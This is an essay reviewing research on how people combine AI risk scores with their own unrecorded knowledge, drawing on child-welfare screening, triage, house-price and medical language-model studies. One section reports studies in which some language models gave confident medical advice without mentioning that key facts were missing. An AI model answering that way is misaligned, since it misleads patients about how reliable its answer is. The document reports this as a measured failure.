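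Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's description of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. In Mollick's account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became lazy and careless, missed some brilliant applicants, and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. This result may be worse than the fact-checking study's because professional recruiters have more skill to lose than amateur fact-checkers. But Mollick's account is second-hand, and the fact-checking team, which cites Dell'Acqua's work, found too little loss of effort to outweigh the benefit of better information. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that people try less hard when they trust an AI, but they don't establish how much this harms their decisions.

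### Call workers who saw the wrong scores

The best evidence from real work comes from a software fault in a risk tool that Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. Call workers either screen a call in, which sends a social worker to investigate the family, or screen it out. The tool uses administrative records to predict whether the county will later remove a child from the home or receive another call about the child, and shows a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the call out.

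The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores, for instance because database queries had returned zeros for families that did have records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have shown. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802. Most of the scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to test whether workers simply followed the score they saw.

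The workers did pay attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different calls. Among calls that should have needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

They didn't follow it blindly, though. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, compared with about 30% of the others. The extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range. Among calls with a correct score high enough to require approval, the screen-in rate hardly depended on the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points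 too low.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they screened in overestimated calls about as often as correctly scored ones. At the top, they resisted somewhat, screening in 57% of the calls that the tool had mistakenly flagged as needing approval to dismiss, compared with 66% of all flagged calls. The blame model would predict this asymmetry, since a worker who dismisses a high-scoring call takes the blame if a child comes to harm. Another, simpler explanation is that a worker can easily notice a record that the tool has missed, but has nothing to notice when a family's record is shorter than its score implies.

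De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers resisted. The workers had heard the call and could still open the records, which held the correct information. They had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without it. The tool also showed only a score. If it had listed the facts behind the score, workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records.

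The data could make the workers look better than they were, because the researchers recalculated the correct scores afterwards, when some of the information had changed, such as which adult the county regarded as the perpetrator. If an investigation uncovered such a change and this raised the recalculated score, the call would look like one that the tool had underestimated and the worker had wisely screened in. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores much less than the zeros did. But the rate at which workers screened in high-risk calls had jumped when the tool arrived, so it is odd that the rate was the same however low the displayed score was. Perhaps workers had learned from the tool what to look for in the records, or some of the recalculated scores reflect what investigators found later.

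The fault also affected recorded factors. A worker who noticed an earlier referral that the tool had counted as zero was correcting a model error, possibly from the records alone. The study can't show how much weight workers gave to a caller's tone of voice, or whether that weight had fallen. It does show that experienced people can keep looking at the underlying evidence when they have a score. According to the theory of reduced search, they might lose that habit.

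### When displacement is likely

Amin and colleagues divide the effect of AI advice into the new information it gives a person and the errors the person makes in combining it with what they already know. Displacement should therefore do the most net harm where the AI adds little. For example, a tool that uses the same chart as an experienced nurse gives her few new facts, but it can still lead her to discount what she saw at the bedside.

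AI advice seems most likely to displace what people already know when that knowledge matters in only a few of their cases and when it is useful but not decisive. A nurse who scores hundreds of ordinary patients will get used to agreeing with the tool, and can easily dismiss a faint doubt about one of them. She is also more likely to set aside what she knows if she expects more blame for a mistake made by overriding the tool than for one made by following it. In the radiology experiment, the radiologists read past patients' X-rays and their readings did not affect anyone's treatment, so they had little reason to fear such blame. That may be partly why they were so willing to trust themselves, and it makes the experiment a weaker guide to hospitals where a missed tumour leads to a lawsuit.

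Whether people keep looking probably depends a great deal on how much extra effort it takes. The Allegheny workers had to listen to the call anyway, and the family's records were on the same computer system, but the nurse has to leave what she is doing and walk to the bed.

Experience working without the tool may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would catch the same errors, but the researchers can't test this with their data.

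## Can a system tell its users what it cannot see?

If people misjudge how much to add to a score, one remedy is to warn them about what the score leaves out. Many tools already show how certain a prediction is. But they calculate that certainty from the same recorded data as the score, so it doesn't drop when the nurse is likely to know something that wasn't recorded.

### Why confidence figures don't help

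Count a patient who deteriorates as 1 and a patient who doesn't as 0. Among patients with a score of 10%, the variance of this outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If Y is the outcome, X is the chart and V is what the nurse sees at the bedside, the variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y | X) = Var(E[Y | X, V] | X) + E[Var(Y | X, V) | X]

0.09 = 0.0225 + 0.0675.

The nurse can explain the 0.0225 by looking at the patients. The one patient in ten who looks gravely ill has a risk 45 percentage points above the average, and the rest are 5 points below it, so the 0.0225 is 0.1 × 0.45² + 0.9 × 0.05². The 0.0675 is the uncertainty that remains after she has looked. Nobody on the ward can remove it, though a blood test might remove some of it.

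On a second, hypothetical ward, every patient with this score really does have a 10% risk, and looking at them reveals nothing more about it. There the split is 0 + 0.09. The charts are the same on both wards, and on both, 100 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate. Any confidence figure that a tool calculates from those data must therefore be the same, even though the nurse's opinion adds information only on the first ward.

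Collecting more charts would make the estimate look better without helping. With records of a million such patients, the hospital could estimate the 10% to within a tenth of a percentage point, but still no patient on the first ward would have a 10% risk. Some developers train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, but with that much data all the models would predict 10%. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a general result of this sort. In its example, a hidden coin decides the answers in one place, but all the training data come from another place, where the answers are random. Collecting more of that data never reveals the coin, although a single observation from the first place would.

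The usual terms for uncertainty add to the confusion. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge and aleatoric if it comes from chance. *JUCAL* (2026) uses a practical version, in which collecting more cases reduces epistemic uncertainty and measuring more features of each case reduces aleatoric uncertainty. By that definition the nurse's 0.0225 is aleatoric, and a manager who takes "aleatoric" to mean "pure chance" will conclude that nobody could do better. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, count unmeasured information as epistemic instead. They argue that people can call an outcome unpredictable only relative to the information they have, and can't know whether they have removed all the removable error.

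*Beyond calibration* (2022) warns that people often mistake a calibrated score for the true probability in each case. An auditor can find some of the variation among cases with the same score if their recorded data differ, but nothing on the triage charts distinguishes the patients who look ill from the others.

### Good probabilities and bad decisions

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a calibrated probability is a safe basis for a decision only if the decision-maker knows nothing relevant beyond the model's data. In the worst case, the recorded data are uninformative and her private information determines the right choice, so if she trusts the probability, she ignores everything useful.

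Their main subject is conformal prediction, in which a tool gives a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. A tool that gave every triage patient a set containing only "won't deteriorate" would meet that guarantee, though it would be right for 95% of the patients who look well and only 45% of those who look gravely ill. The 90% is an average, but Hullman and colleagues note that even researchers sometimes describe it as a guarantee for each individual.

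A nurse who understands all this and tries to weigh the score against her own worry can still go wrong. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that a perfectly calibrated score can make the best decision nearly impossible to find. In the example that follows, two groups of patients are equally large, and a monitored bed is worthwhile when a patient's risk is above 50%.

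| Tool's score | Is the nurse worried? | Share of the group | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 20% | 60% |
| 20% | No | 80% | 10% |
| 40% | Yes | 50% | 45% |
| 40% | No | 50% | 35% |

The scores are calibrated, and patients who worry the nurse are at higher risk on the whole. Suppose the patients at 40% have a fever already on the chart. The fever also causes the nurse's worry, so her worry adds little information. When a patient at 20% worries her, the cause must be something that isn't on the chart. Of two patients who worry her equally, she should therefore give a bed to the one with the lower score. Few people would think of that rule, and any rule that treats a higher score as a stronger reason for a bed misjudges one of these groups.

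Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez would fix this by adjusting the score to the person's confidence. The nurse would first enter whether she was worried, and the tool would then show the figure from the last column. A comparison across only four tasks suggests that people decide better when a tool's figures fit their confidence in this way.

Their remedy works because it adds the nurse's judgment to the data. ExpertTest also depends on adding experts' judgment. Alur and colleagues used it on emergency doctors' decisions to show that the doctors knew something beyond the nine recorded facts, but the test couldn't identify what it was. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points to a related clue. If the records are enough to predict experts' decisions in some group of cases, those decisions don't depend on anything unrecorded. If experts decide differently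 about cases with the same records, they may be using unrecorded information, or they may just be inconsistent.

### Five kinds of warning

Without such data, designers have to rely on what they and the users can think of. The table compares five signals they could add to a score.

| Signal | Missing factors it can bring to light | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List of the inputs used | Anything the user thinks of and can't find on the list | Factors that don't occur to the user |
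| List of known missing factors | Anything the designers thought of, including impressions and wishes | Factors that didn't occur to the designers |
| Prompt at each case | The same factors, while the user can still go and check | The same omissions |
| Warning that a case is unusual | Complications that leave a trace in the records | Unrecorded facts about a patient with an ordinary chart |
| Abstention | Factors that matter where the recorded data leave the answer in doubt | Factors that would overturn a confident prediction |

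A list of inputs is the only one of these that can expose an omission the designers didn't foresee. A nurse who reads that the tool uses age, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen can see that it leaves out the patient's appearance and any test results on file. But noticing what is missing from a list can be hard. Child-welfare hotline workers have hundreds of features available to them, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people who read a list of causes think too little about what isn't on it.

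If a system lists the factors its score leaves out, a clinician has less to work out for herself. The list can include things nobody could put into a database. For example, "the score doesn't reflect how the patient looks" directs her attention to the patient's face without requiring her to describe it. The list can also cover values, such as what the patient wants. Showing it with each case reminds her while she can still act on it, but she may stop reading a message that never changes.

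Software produces warnings about unusual cases differently, by comparing each new case with past ones. These warnings help when a patient's combination of readings is rare. But the patient with the grey face has an ordinary chart, so no warning appears, and its absence may even reassure the nurse.

Abstention has the same weakness. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help the person. Agarwal and Moehring found that the best policy for their fact-checkers was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and pass the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing beyond the benefit of dividing the cases.

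That division makes sense if people have the least to add in confident cases. On the triage ward, it could do serious harm. If a hospital gives monitored beds to patients who score at least 20%, it might treat a score of 10% as safe enough to automate. For every 1,000 patients with that score, 100 who look gravely ill would then go without a monitored bed, and 55 of them would deteriorate.

It is much easier to show people where the model has information they lack. Guo and colleagues built an explanation that highlights the features that give a model information missing from people's own predictions, and designed an experiment on house prices to test it. The calculation requires records of the features, the outcomes and people's predictions, so it can't be done for an unrecorded factor.

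None of the five signals can detect a factor that neither the designers nor the users have thought of. A hospital that has recorded its doctors' decisions can use ExpertTest to learn that something is missing, but not if the doctors have overlooked it too.

### Prompts about missing features of houses

Holstein and colleagues tested two of these signals, an early list of missing factors and a prompt at each case. They recruited 664 people in the United States through Facebook, Nextdoor and the survey site Prolific. Each person used a model to help predict the sale prices of 24 houses in Ames, Iowa, without being told the town's name. They saw the actual price after each of the first 12 predictions but not after the last 12, which were the ones that counted. Everyone got $6, and the most accurate tenth got another $6.

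Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model had only five. The researchers hid the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish from the model. With all eight facts, its accuracy would have been 81% instead of 70%. To stop people from simply adding something to every prediction, they chose houses so that the hidden facts would raise the model's estimate for half and lower it for the other half.

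One of the three groups was a control and saw no prompts. The second group read once, at the start, which three facts the model lacked. The third group read this too, and for every house also saw the three facts highlighted, with a reminder that the model didn't have them.

Experienced house-hunters had tended to disregard the model and work from the facts themselves, including those the model had already used. The constant reminders led them to rely much more on the model's figure plus the facts it lacked. Less experienced people who saw the reminders gave the materials rating about 40% more weight than those who didn't. One participant handled the gaps in the model very well by starting from its prediction, assuming that it stood for a house with average materials and one or two bathrooms, and adjusting from there.

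Neither the single prompt nor the constant reminders clearly improved predictions. People's predictions were more accurate than the model's in every group, by an average of $17,466 a house without prompts, $15,560 with the single prompt and $20,226 with constant reminders. The differences between groups could be due to chance, although the reminders may have helped modestly.

Among the 492 less experienced participants, the single early prompt increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suspect that it made them trust the model less without helping them use it better. These participants also guessed higher prices overall, perhaps because they remembered that something was missing but not what. The increase in errors was small, at 0.035 of a standard deviation, and barely statistically significant. The analysis also treated each person's 12 predictions as independent, which makes a result look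 more certain than it is. The experiment gives designers a reason to be careful with one-off warnings, but doesn't establish that they do harm.

People may have had little need for reminders. They saw only eight facts on the screen and got feedback on 12 houses, so they could learn by themselves which facts mattered, and 80% mentioned at least one hidden fact when they explained their method. A hotline worker, who has hundreds of facts and may wait months to learn how a family fared, has much less chance to work out which ones matter.

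Telling users that a model lacks a factor may also lead them to double count. The type of heating, for example, predicts prices well by itself, but adding it would have improved the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 6.2 points for the rating and 4.6 for the bathrooms. Facts such as the age of the house already carry most of the same information. Someone who reads that the model lacks the heating type might therefore adjust for information the model mostly has already. Less experienced people who saw prompts did start to use the heating type during training, then stopped. They had feedback to correct them, and the heating hardly varied between houses. If nobody records a factor, designers have no data to check whether a prompt about it would lead to double counting.

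### Showing people which inputs an algorithm uses

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, the study of demand forecasts that identified naive advice weighting, reports a much better result. In its second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced prediction error by 25% by showing people which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it used them.

The difference is probably due in part to the mistakes people were making. A list of inputs helps people who would otherwise give the algorithm the same weight every time, because it lets them work out when they have something to add. In the house-price task, the same three facts were always missing and two of them nearly always mattered, so a person could find one good method and keep using it.

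The wording may also matter. If people are shown which factors the algorithm uses, they can also work out when it is safe to accept its answer, whereas a list of missing factors mainly gives them reasons to doubt it. One experienced house-hunter in the single-prompt group wrote that the predictions hadn't helped, "especially since they were missing information". This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has compared the two wordings on the same task.

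In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced error by 34% by helping people recognise their private information and telling them how to use it. People were told to use it only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction, not to make a separate prediction and average the two. The nurse would start at 10% and decide how much the patient's grey face should change that figure, or stay at 10% if she hasn't seen the patient.

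A nurse may not know how much her own look at the patient is worth, and a list of the tool's inputs won't show her. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a person who is unsure how good her information is compared with the AI's can still be certain of gaining on average if her errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the AI's. A nurse and a tool that rely on the same chart will often err in the same direction, so she loses that assurance.

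### Language models that could ask

A language model can ask for a fact that has no column in the data, which a scoring formula can't do. Its training text includes a great deal of medicine, so it can work out that a patient's colour matters even if the hospital has never recorded it. In principle it could list the missing factors for each patient and ask about them.

Models often fail to tell users what information is missing. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gave reasoning models mathematics problems with a necessary fact or the question itself removed. The models asked for what was missing only about 25% of the time, and about 50% when the instructions told them to ask. When they did ask, they usually asked for the right thing, which suggests that they have more trouble deciding to ask than noticing what is missing.

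Medical AI can also fail to tell users that information is missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of a user's last message and checked whether models would point out the gap. One model wrote a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression without mentioning that key facts might be missing. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash identified a message as incomplete but still gave a confident answer. Claude Opus did much better. Only three of its 50 answers were weak, and none of those was a confident reply to a question it couldn't properly answer.

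The measured failure rate depends partly on who grades the answers. In the study, human raters and AI judges disagreed about which answers were unsafe. Some answers counted as failures gave cautious, conditional advice that a clinician might accept, but a grader who only looks for a clarifying question would mark them down.

When a system lacks a fact about a user's situation, asking for it isn't always the best response. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) looked at how a medical expert handled questions that depended on a patient's unseen circumstances. Of 171 expert answers, 36 described what to look for so that the patient could recognise it, 5 gave the patient a test to apply, and only 4 asked for clarification. If a patient at home asks which of two tubes to clean, for example, an expert who can't see them can say "the one with the blue clamp", and the patient can find it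 by looking. Giving seven models more medical and procedural information reduced their errors but didn't eliminate them. One of the errors was to treat facts the patient had already given as unknown, so a model can also identify gaps that don't exist.

Models that do ask questions may leave out important ones. In the simulated consultations of *AIPatient Arena* (2026), the most common omission for most models was the patient's medical history. DeepSeek-V3 failed to ask about it 95% of the time. Models also repeated questions and tended to accept vague answers without following them up. A good interviewer would keep asking, because a vague answer is often all people can give about something they have sensed but can't easily describe.

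*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports how many pieces of information 32 models requested in each of three rounds. Every model requested less each round. Claude Opus 4.5 went from an average of 12.0 requests in the first round to 3.0 in the third, and Mistral 3.1 Medium went from 2.6 to 1.1. The decline could be sensible if the models already had enough information, and more requests aren't necessarily better. But the patients' needs don't easily explain a nearly fivefold difference between models in the first round, so some models must be requesting too little or too much.

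### Whether users supply what is missing

A model that asks good questions still depends on users' answers. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations, explains that patients leave out details partly because they don't know which ones matter. One patient asked how to lower a lab value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done.

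*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much harm this does. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of these, name the conditions they might have and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

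The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse at this than people who didn't use the models, and were no better at choosing what to do.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, so they often lacked facts that the full scenario contained. Many users then left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. This second loss was larger, so a model that obtained every missing fact would solve less than half of the problem.

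Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what users had left out. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms later, some in response to the model's questions and some unprompted, and the other nine never did. The sample is small, and the models, from 2024, are much weaker than current ones. A newer model might request more information from the nine, but it would still need them to provide it.

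Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated ones played by a language model. The models being tested scored better with simulated participants than with real people, and the simulated results only weakly predicted the real ones. This is a reason to discount the more encouraging figures from tests like *AIPatient Arena*, whose simulated patients answer every question from a record.

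The participants in this trial had an advantage over real patients, because they had the symptoms written down in front of them. A patient at home has to notice a symptom before he can report it, and if he hasn't thought to check for it, he will only do so if the model prompts him.

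## Can unrecorded judgment be given weight without letting in error?

Suppose the nurse has seen the patient's grey face and knows that the tool has no record of it. The hospital still has to decide how much weight to give her judgment. Showing her the score and letting her make the final decision often isn't enough. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared how well people did alone, an algorithm did alone, and people did with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16 of them. Researchers have tried to improve on this by changing what they ask people for, how much weight they give the answers, and when they show people the advice.

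### Asking for an adjustment

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking the nurse how much the tool should change its risk figure to account for information that she has and it doesn't use. They call her answer a private information adjustment. For the patient with the grey face she says "add 45 points", and for a patient who looks well she says "take off 5". The more obvious method is to ask her for the patient's risk and feed that into the tool as another input.

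Asking the nurse only for an adjustment helps because people handle recorded data inconsistently. To estimate the whole risk, she has to work out what the chart implies and then add her impression. When tired, she may read a chart that implies a 10% risk as 25%, see that the patient looks well, take off 5 points and answer "20%". The tool would receive the same answer if she had read the chart correctly and noticed something worrying. If she gives only the adjustment, she says "take off 5", and her misreading doesn't enter the calculation.

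Let X be the tool's figure and U the amount by which her impression should change it. Let e be her random error with the chart, and f her random error in judging what the impression is worth. Her two possible answers are

forecast = X + e + U + f

adjustment = U + f.

The tool can subtract X from her forecast, but it is then left with U + e + f, which is a noisier guide to U. In the triage example, U has a variance of 0.0225. Suppose her errors are typically 15 points with the chart and 5 points with the impression, and that the hospital has enough past cases to work out how much weight her answers deserve. Her adjustment then delivers

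0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.0025) = 90%

of the improvement that her impression could make, while her forecast delivers 47%. If she never made mistakes with the chart, the two answers would be equally useful. They would also be nearly equal if she were bad at reading faces. With errors of 30 points there, the shares are 20% and 17%. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove these patterns in general and found support for them in experiments with students and Mechanical Turk workers. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, a 2022 paper of that title, describes the method as a way to improve AI predictions of how long operations will take, even if people's own predictions are worse than the AI's.

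The nurse does need some idea of how much weight her impression deserves. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews experiments in which people judged the value of their information fairly well. Volunteers who forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach took account of whether temperature was a strong or a weak predictor. Business students who received rumours about the future of a data series used the correct ones and quickly identified the false ones. But these people saw the same kind of hint repeatedly, whereas a nurse may see a truly alarming face only occasionally.

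She also needs to know which factors the tool uses, or she may add points for a fever that it has already counted. Nor can she add 45 points to every score, because a score of 60% would become 105%. If the look multiplies the odds by eleven, a risk of 10% rises by 45 points to 55%, but a risk of 60% rises by only 34 points to 94%.

Surgeons already have a crude version of this method. The ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator, which estimates the risk of complications for almost any operation, lets them adjust the result for intuition. The adjustment adds one standard deviation to the risk, however accurate the surgeon's past intuitions have been. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that Jayson Marwaha, a surgical resident at Georgetown University, and his colleagues wanted to know whether they could adjust for intuition more precisely.

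### Giving weight where judgment has proved useful

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) uses past cases to decide how much weight to give experts' unrecorded judgment. The group's earlier method, ExpertTest, detects whether experts know anything that isn't in the records. The newer method looks for the kinds of cases in which the experts' knowledge helps.

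1. Choose the class of models that the hospital could realistically use.
2. Sort past patients into groups within which none of those models can tell who will do worse.
3. In each group, fit a line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment.
4. For a new patient, find the right group and apply its line to what the expert says.

Patients in a group are "indistinguishable" if every model f in the class satisfies

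|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

within the group, where X is the recorded data, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. In other words, the models' predictions are almost unrelated to what happens to the patients in that group.

The triage patients with a score of 10% are such a group. If the nurse flags everyone who looks gravely ill, the line gives 55% for flagged patients and 5% for the rest. If her flags were unrelated to outcomes, the line would be flat and everyone would stay at 10%, however confident she was. Alur and colleagues prove that, compared with the best model in the class, the line reduces squared error by at least four times the square of the covariance between judgment and outcome (apart from a small allowance for α). The covariance here is 0.045, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.0081, and the actual reduction is 0.0225.

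The researchers tried the method on the emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Grouping 2,893 of them by all nine facts in the standard score produced 669 groups, most too small to show anything. The researchers then required only that no short decision tree (at most three yes-or-no questions in a row) could separate the patients in a group, which produced seven groups. Among the other 724 patients, the doctors' decisions were still related to outcomes within these groups.

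Adding the doctors' decisions reduced the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason the improvement was so small is that the doctors admitted nearly everyone, so a decision to admit was a poor measure of how worried they were. A numerical rating of each doctor's worry might have been more useful.

A hospital can also use the groups to choose which decisions to automate. For each of the seven groups, it could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the doctor. One policy automatically admits the highest-risk group, where doctors admitted everyone anyway, and leaves the other groups to doctors. Another automates 86% of decisions and leaves to doctors only the group where their judgment adds most. For every 1,000 patients, this second policy would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions but send home about 10 more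 people who needed admission. It would admit 97.4% of those who need it, which Alur and colleagues note is below the 99% that medical guidelines expect. They also chose the attractive policies from 2,187 candidates by their results on the same 724 patients, so some of these policies probably look better than they are.

Short decision trees are a weak standard of comparison, because doctors who beat them may be using unrecorded facts or just combining the nine recorded ones in a more complicated way. The method also gives each judgment the weight that such judgments deserve on average in its group so, like a fixed weight on advice, it can miss a rare but decisive fact such as a broken leg.

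### Seeing the score later, or only sometimes

A hospital can instead leave the final estimate to the nurse and change when she sees the score. If she records her own estimate first, it reflects her private information without the score's influence. The hospital can then use her record to test what she knows.

Noti and Chen compared this arrangement with their system of selective advice, which they had trained on 6,250 predictions by other people. On Mechanical Turk, 1,096 people estimated how likely each of 50 real defendants was to break the terms of their release. Everyone first answered without help. The selective system then used the defendant's record, the algorithm's estimate and the person's own answer to predict which estimate was closer to the truth. If it predicted that the algorithm's was closer, the person saw that estimate and could change their answer.

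In the table, a weight of 1 means that people adopted the advice exactly, and 0 means that they ignored it.

| When people saw the advice | Mean squared error | Average weight on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | |
| On random cases | 0.245 | 0.77 |
| After every first answer | 0.230 | 0.32 |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.219 | 0.81 |
| Whenever the algorithm really was closer | 0.175 | 0.79 |

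The selective system showed advice in 37% of cases and did better than constant advice. But the algorithm alone had an error of about 0.20, and even the selective group's result isn't impressive. About 32.6% of the defendants in the data broke their terms, so answering "33%" for every defendant would have given an error of 0.22.

Constant advice also changed people's first answers. The algorithm never estimated a risk of 0%. People without advice did so for 10.5% of defendants, and these answers were more accurate than their others. People who saw the algorithm's estimate for every case almost stopped answering 0%, even though they gave their first answer before seeing it. With selective advice, people still answered 0% for 11.0% of defendants. Recording a judgment before seeing a patient's score therefore protects it from that score, but not from habits formed by seeing earlier ones.

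The participants had only a written description of each defendant, so they had little or no private information to protect. On a ward, Noti and Chen's training method could cause problems. Their system learned to show advice when the algorithm's figure was likely to be closer than the participant's to what happened, counting a violation as 100% and no violation as 0%. Suppose a nurse correctly puts a patient's risk at 45% and the tool's figure is 10%. The patient has a 55% chance of being fine, in which case the tool's figure will be closer, so a system trained this way would show the tool's figure even though the nurse's is correct. A designer could avoid this by training the system to minimise expected squared error.

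The selective group's mistakes fit this explanation. They wrongly rated fewer harmless defendants as high-risk than people who got constant advice (22.9% against 38.0%), but they missed more of the defendants who went on to break their terms (51.4% against 41.8%). People also followed advice more closely when they saw it less often, so a badly chosen warning could do more damage in a selective system.

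### Recommendations designed around what people know

McLaughlin and Spiess change the advice itself. In their online hiring game, 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on the role and on which of five personality types they had. Players were shown only the role, while the algorithm used only the type. Every engineering applicant was good, compared with 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. Players could look at a chart of the whole pool. The best use of either the role or the type alone would have led to the right decision 76% of the time.

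An ordinary predictive algorithm recommends hiring applicants of a given type if at least half of them are good. Type E meets this threshold only because of the engineers, whom a sensible player would hire anyway. Fewer than half of the type-E applicants for sales and communications are good, so the "complementary" algorithm, which leaves out the engineers, recommends against hiring type E. Two more versions withhold the recommendation for types where the player's knowledge of the role is a better guide.

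| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, sometimes withheld | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, sometimes withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |

On its own, the complementary algorithm would have made worse decisions than the predictive one. It helped players more because its mistakes were mostly about engineers, and players knew enough to ignore it there. A perfect player using the last version would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions. Real players did no better with that version than with the simpler complementary one, perhaps because its advice was harder to follow.

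In this game the designers knew exactly what the players knew, and they screened out the roughly 35% of people who failed questions about the rules. A hospital has neither advantage. Suppose it assumes that nurses will always act when a patient's face is grey, and designs the tool for the remaining patients. The tool would then show a risk of 5% instead of 10%, which is correct for patients who look well. But a new nurse who trusts the tool would also see 5% for a grey-faced patient whose risk is 55%. The design depends on people overriding the tool, and they may be reluctant to if they expect blame for a mistake made against its advice.

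McLaughlin and Spiess also show how to use records of people's unassisted decisions to design recommendations that concentrate on their mistakes. This assumes that people are more willing to follow advice where their own decisions are poor. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only a quarter of its proper weight, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

### Cues in place of a verdict

A tool can also give people information and leave the conclusion to them. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built displays for doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their model finds the 100 past patients whose records most resemble the current patient's. From those patients, the displays show, for example, which of the current patient's features are unusual, how often doctors chose a treatment in similar cases and whether risk differed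 with the treatment. Only one of the eight kinds of cue is a recommended plan.

The researchers first followed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four complicated cases, three with a display and one without. Some cues helped the doctors resolve contradictions in a case, and others led them to consider alternatives or to prefer one plan. A doctor who uses such cues can bring in what she has noticed while she is still deciding, and doesn't have to overrule anything to act on it.

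A possible drawback of making people answer first is that the AI's advice then has less influence. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that recommendations can fail to change experts' decisions if they arrive after the expert has formed a judgment.

The study didn't measure whether the cues led to better treatment. In the think-aloud sessions, doctors joined by video and worked from past patients' records, so they had no bedside impressions for the cues to protect or crowd out. Every cue also comes from recorded data. A figure such as "Doctors gave fluids to 70 of 100 similar patients" may push aside a remark about how this patient looks, just as a risk score can. The researchers removed data recorded after staff had switched a patient to comfort care alone, because survival was no longer the aim. The comparisons therefore suit patients whose doctors are trying to prolong their lives, and could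 mislead a doctor whose patient wants something else.

### Judging the parts before the whole

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend in *Noise* (2021) that people delay intuition without excluding it. People would decide in advance which aspects of a case matter, rate each one separately on the facts, and only then consider the ratings together and make an overall judgment, which can differ from their average. The triage nurse might rate the patient's breathing, colour and alertness, look at the tool's score, and then give her own estimate of the risk. The delay is meant to stop an early impression from affecting how she sees the rest, as it may have done for the interviewers who made sense of random answers.

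The idea goes back to Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been assessing recruits by general impression, which barely predicted how they would perform. Kahneman had them ask factual questions and rate six traits one at a time. When they complained that he was turning them into robots, he told them to finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. The sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better than the old impressions had, and the closing intuitive score was about as accurate as the sum.

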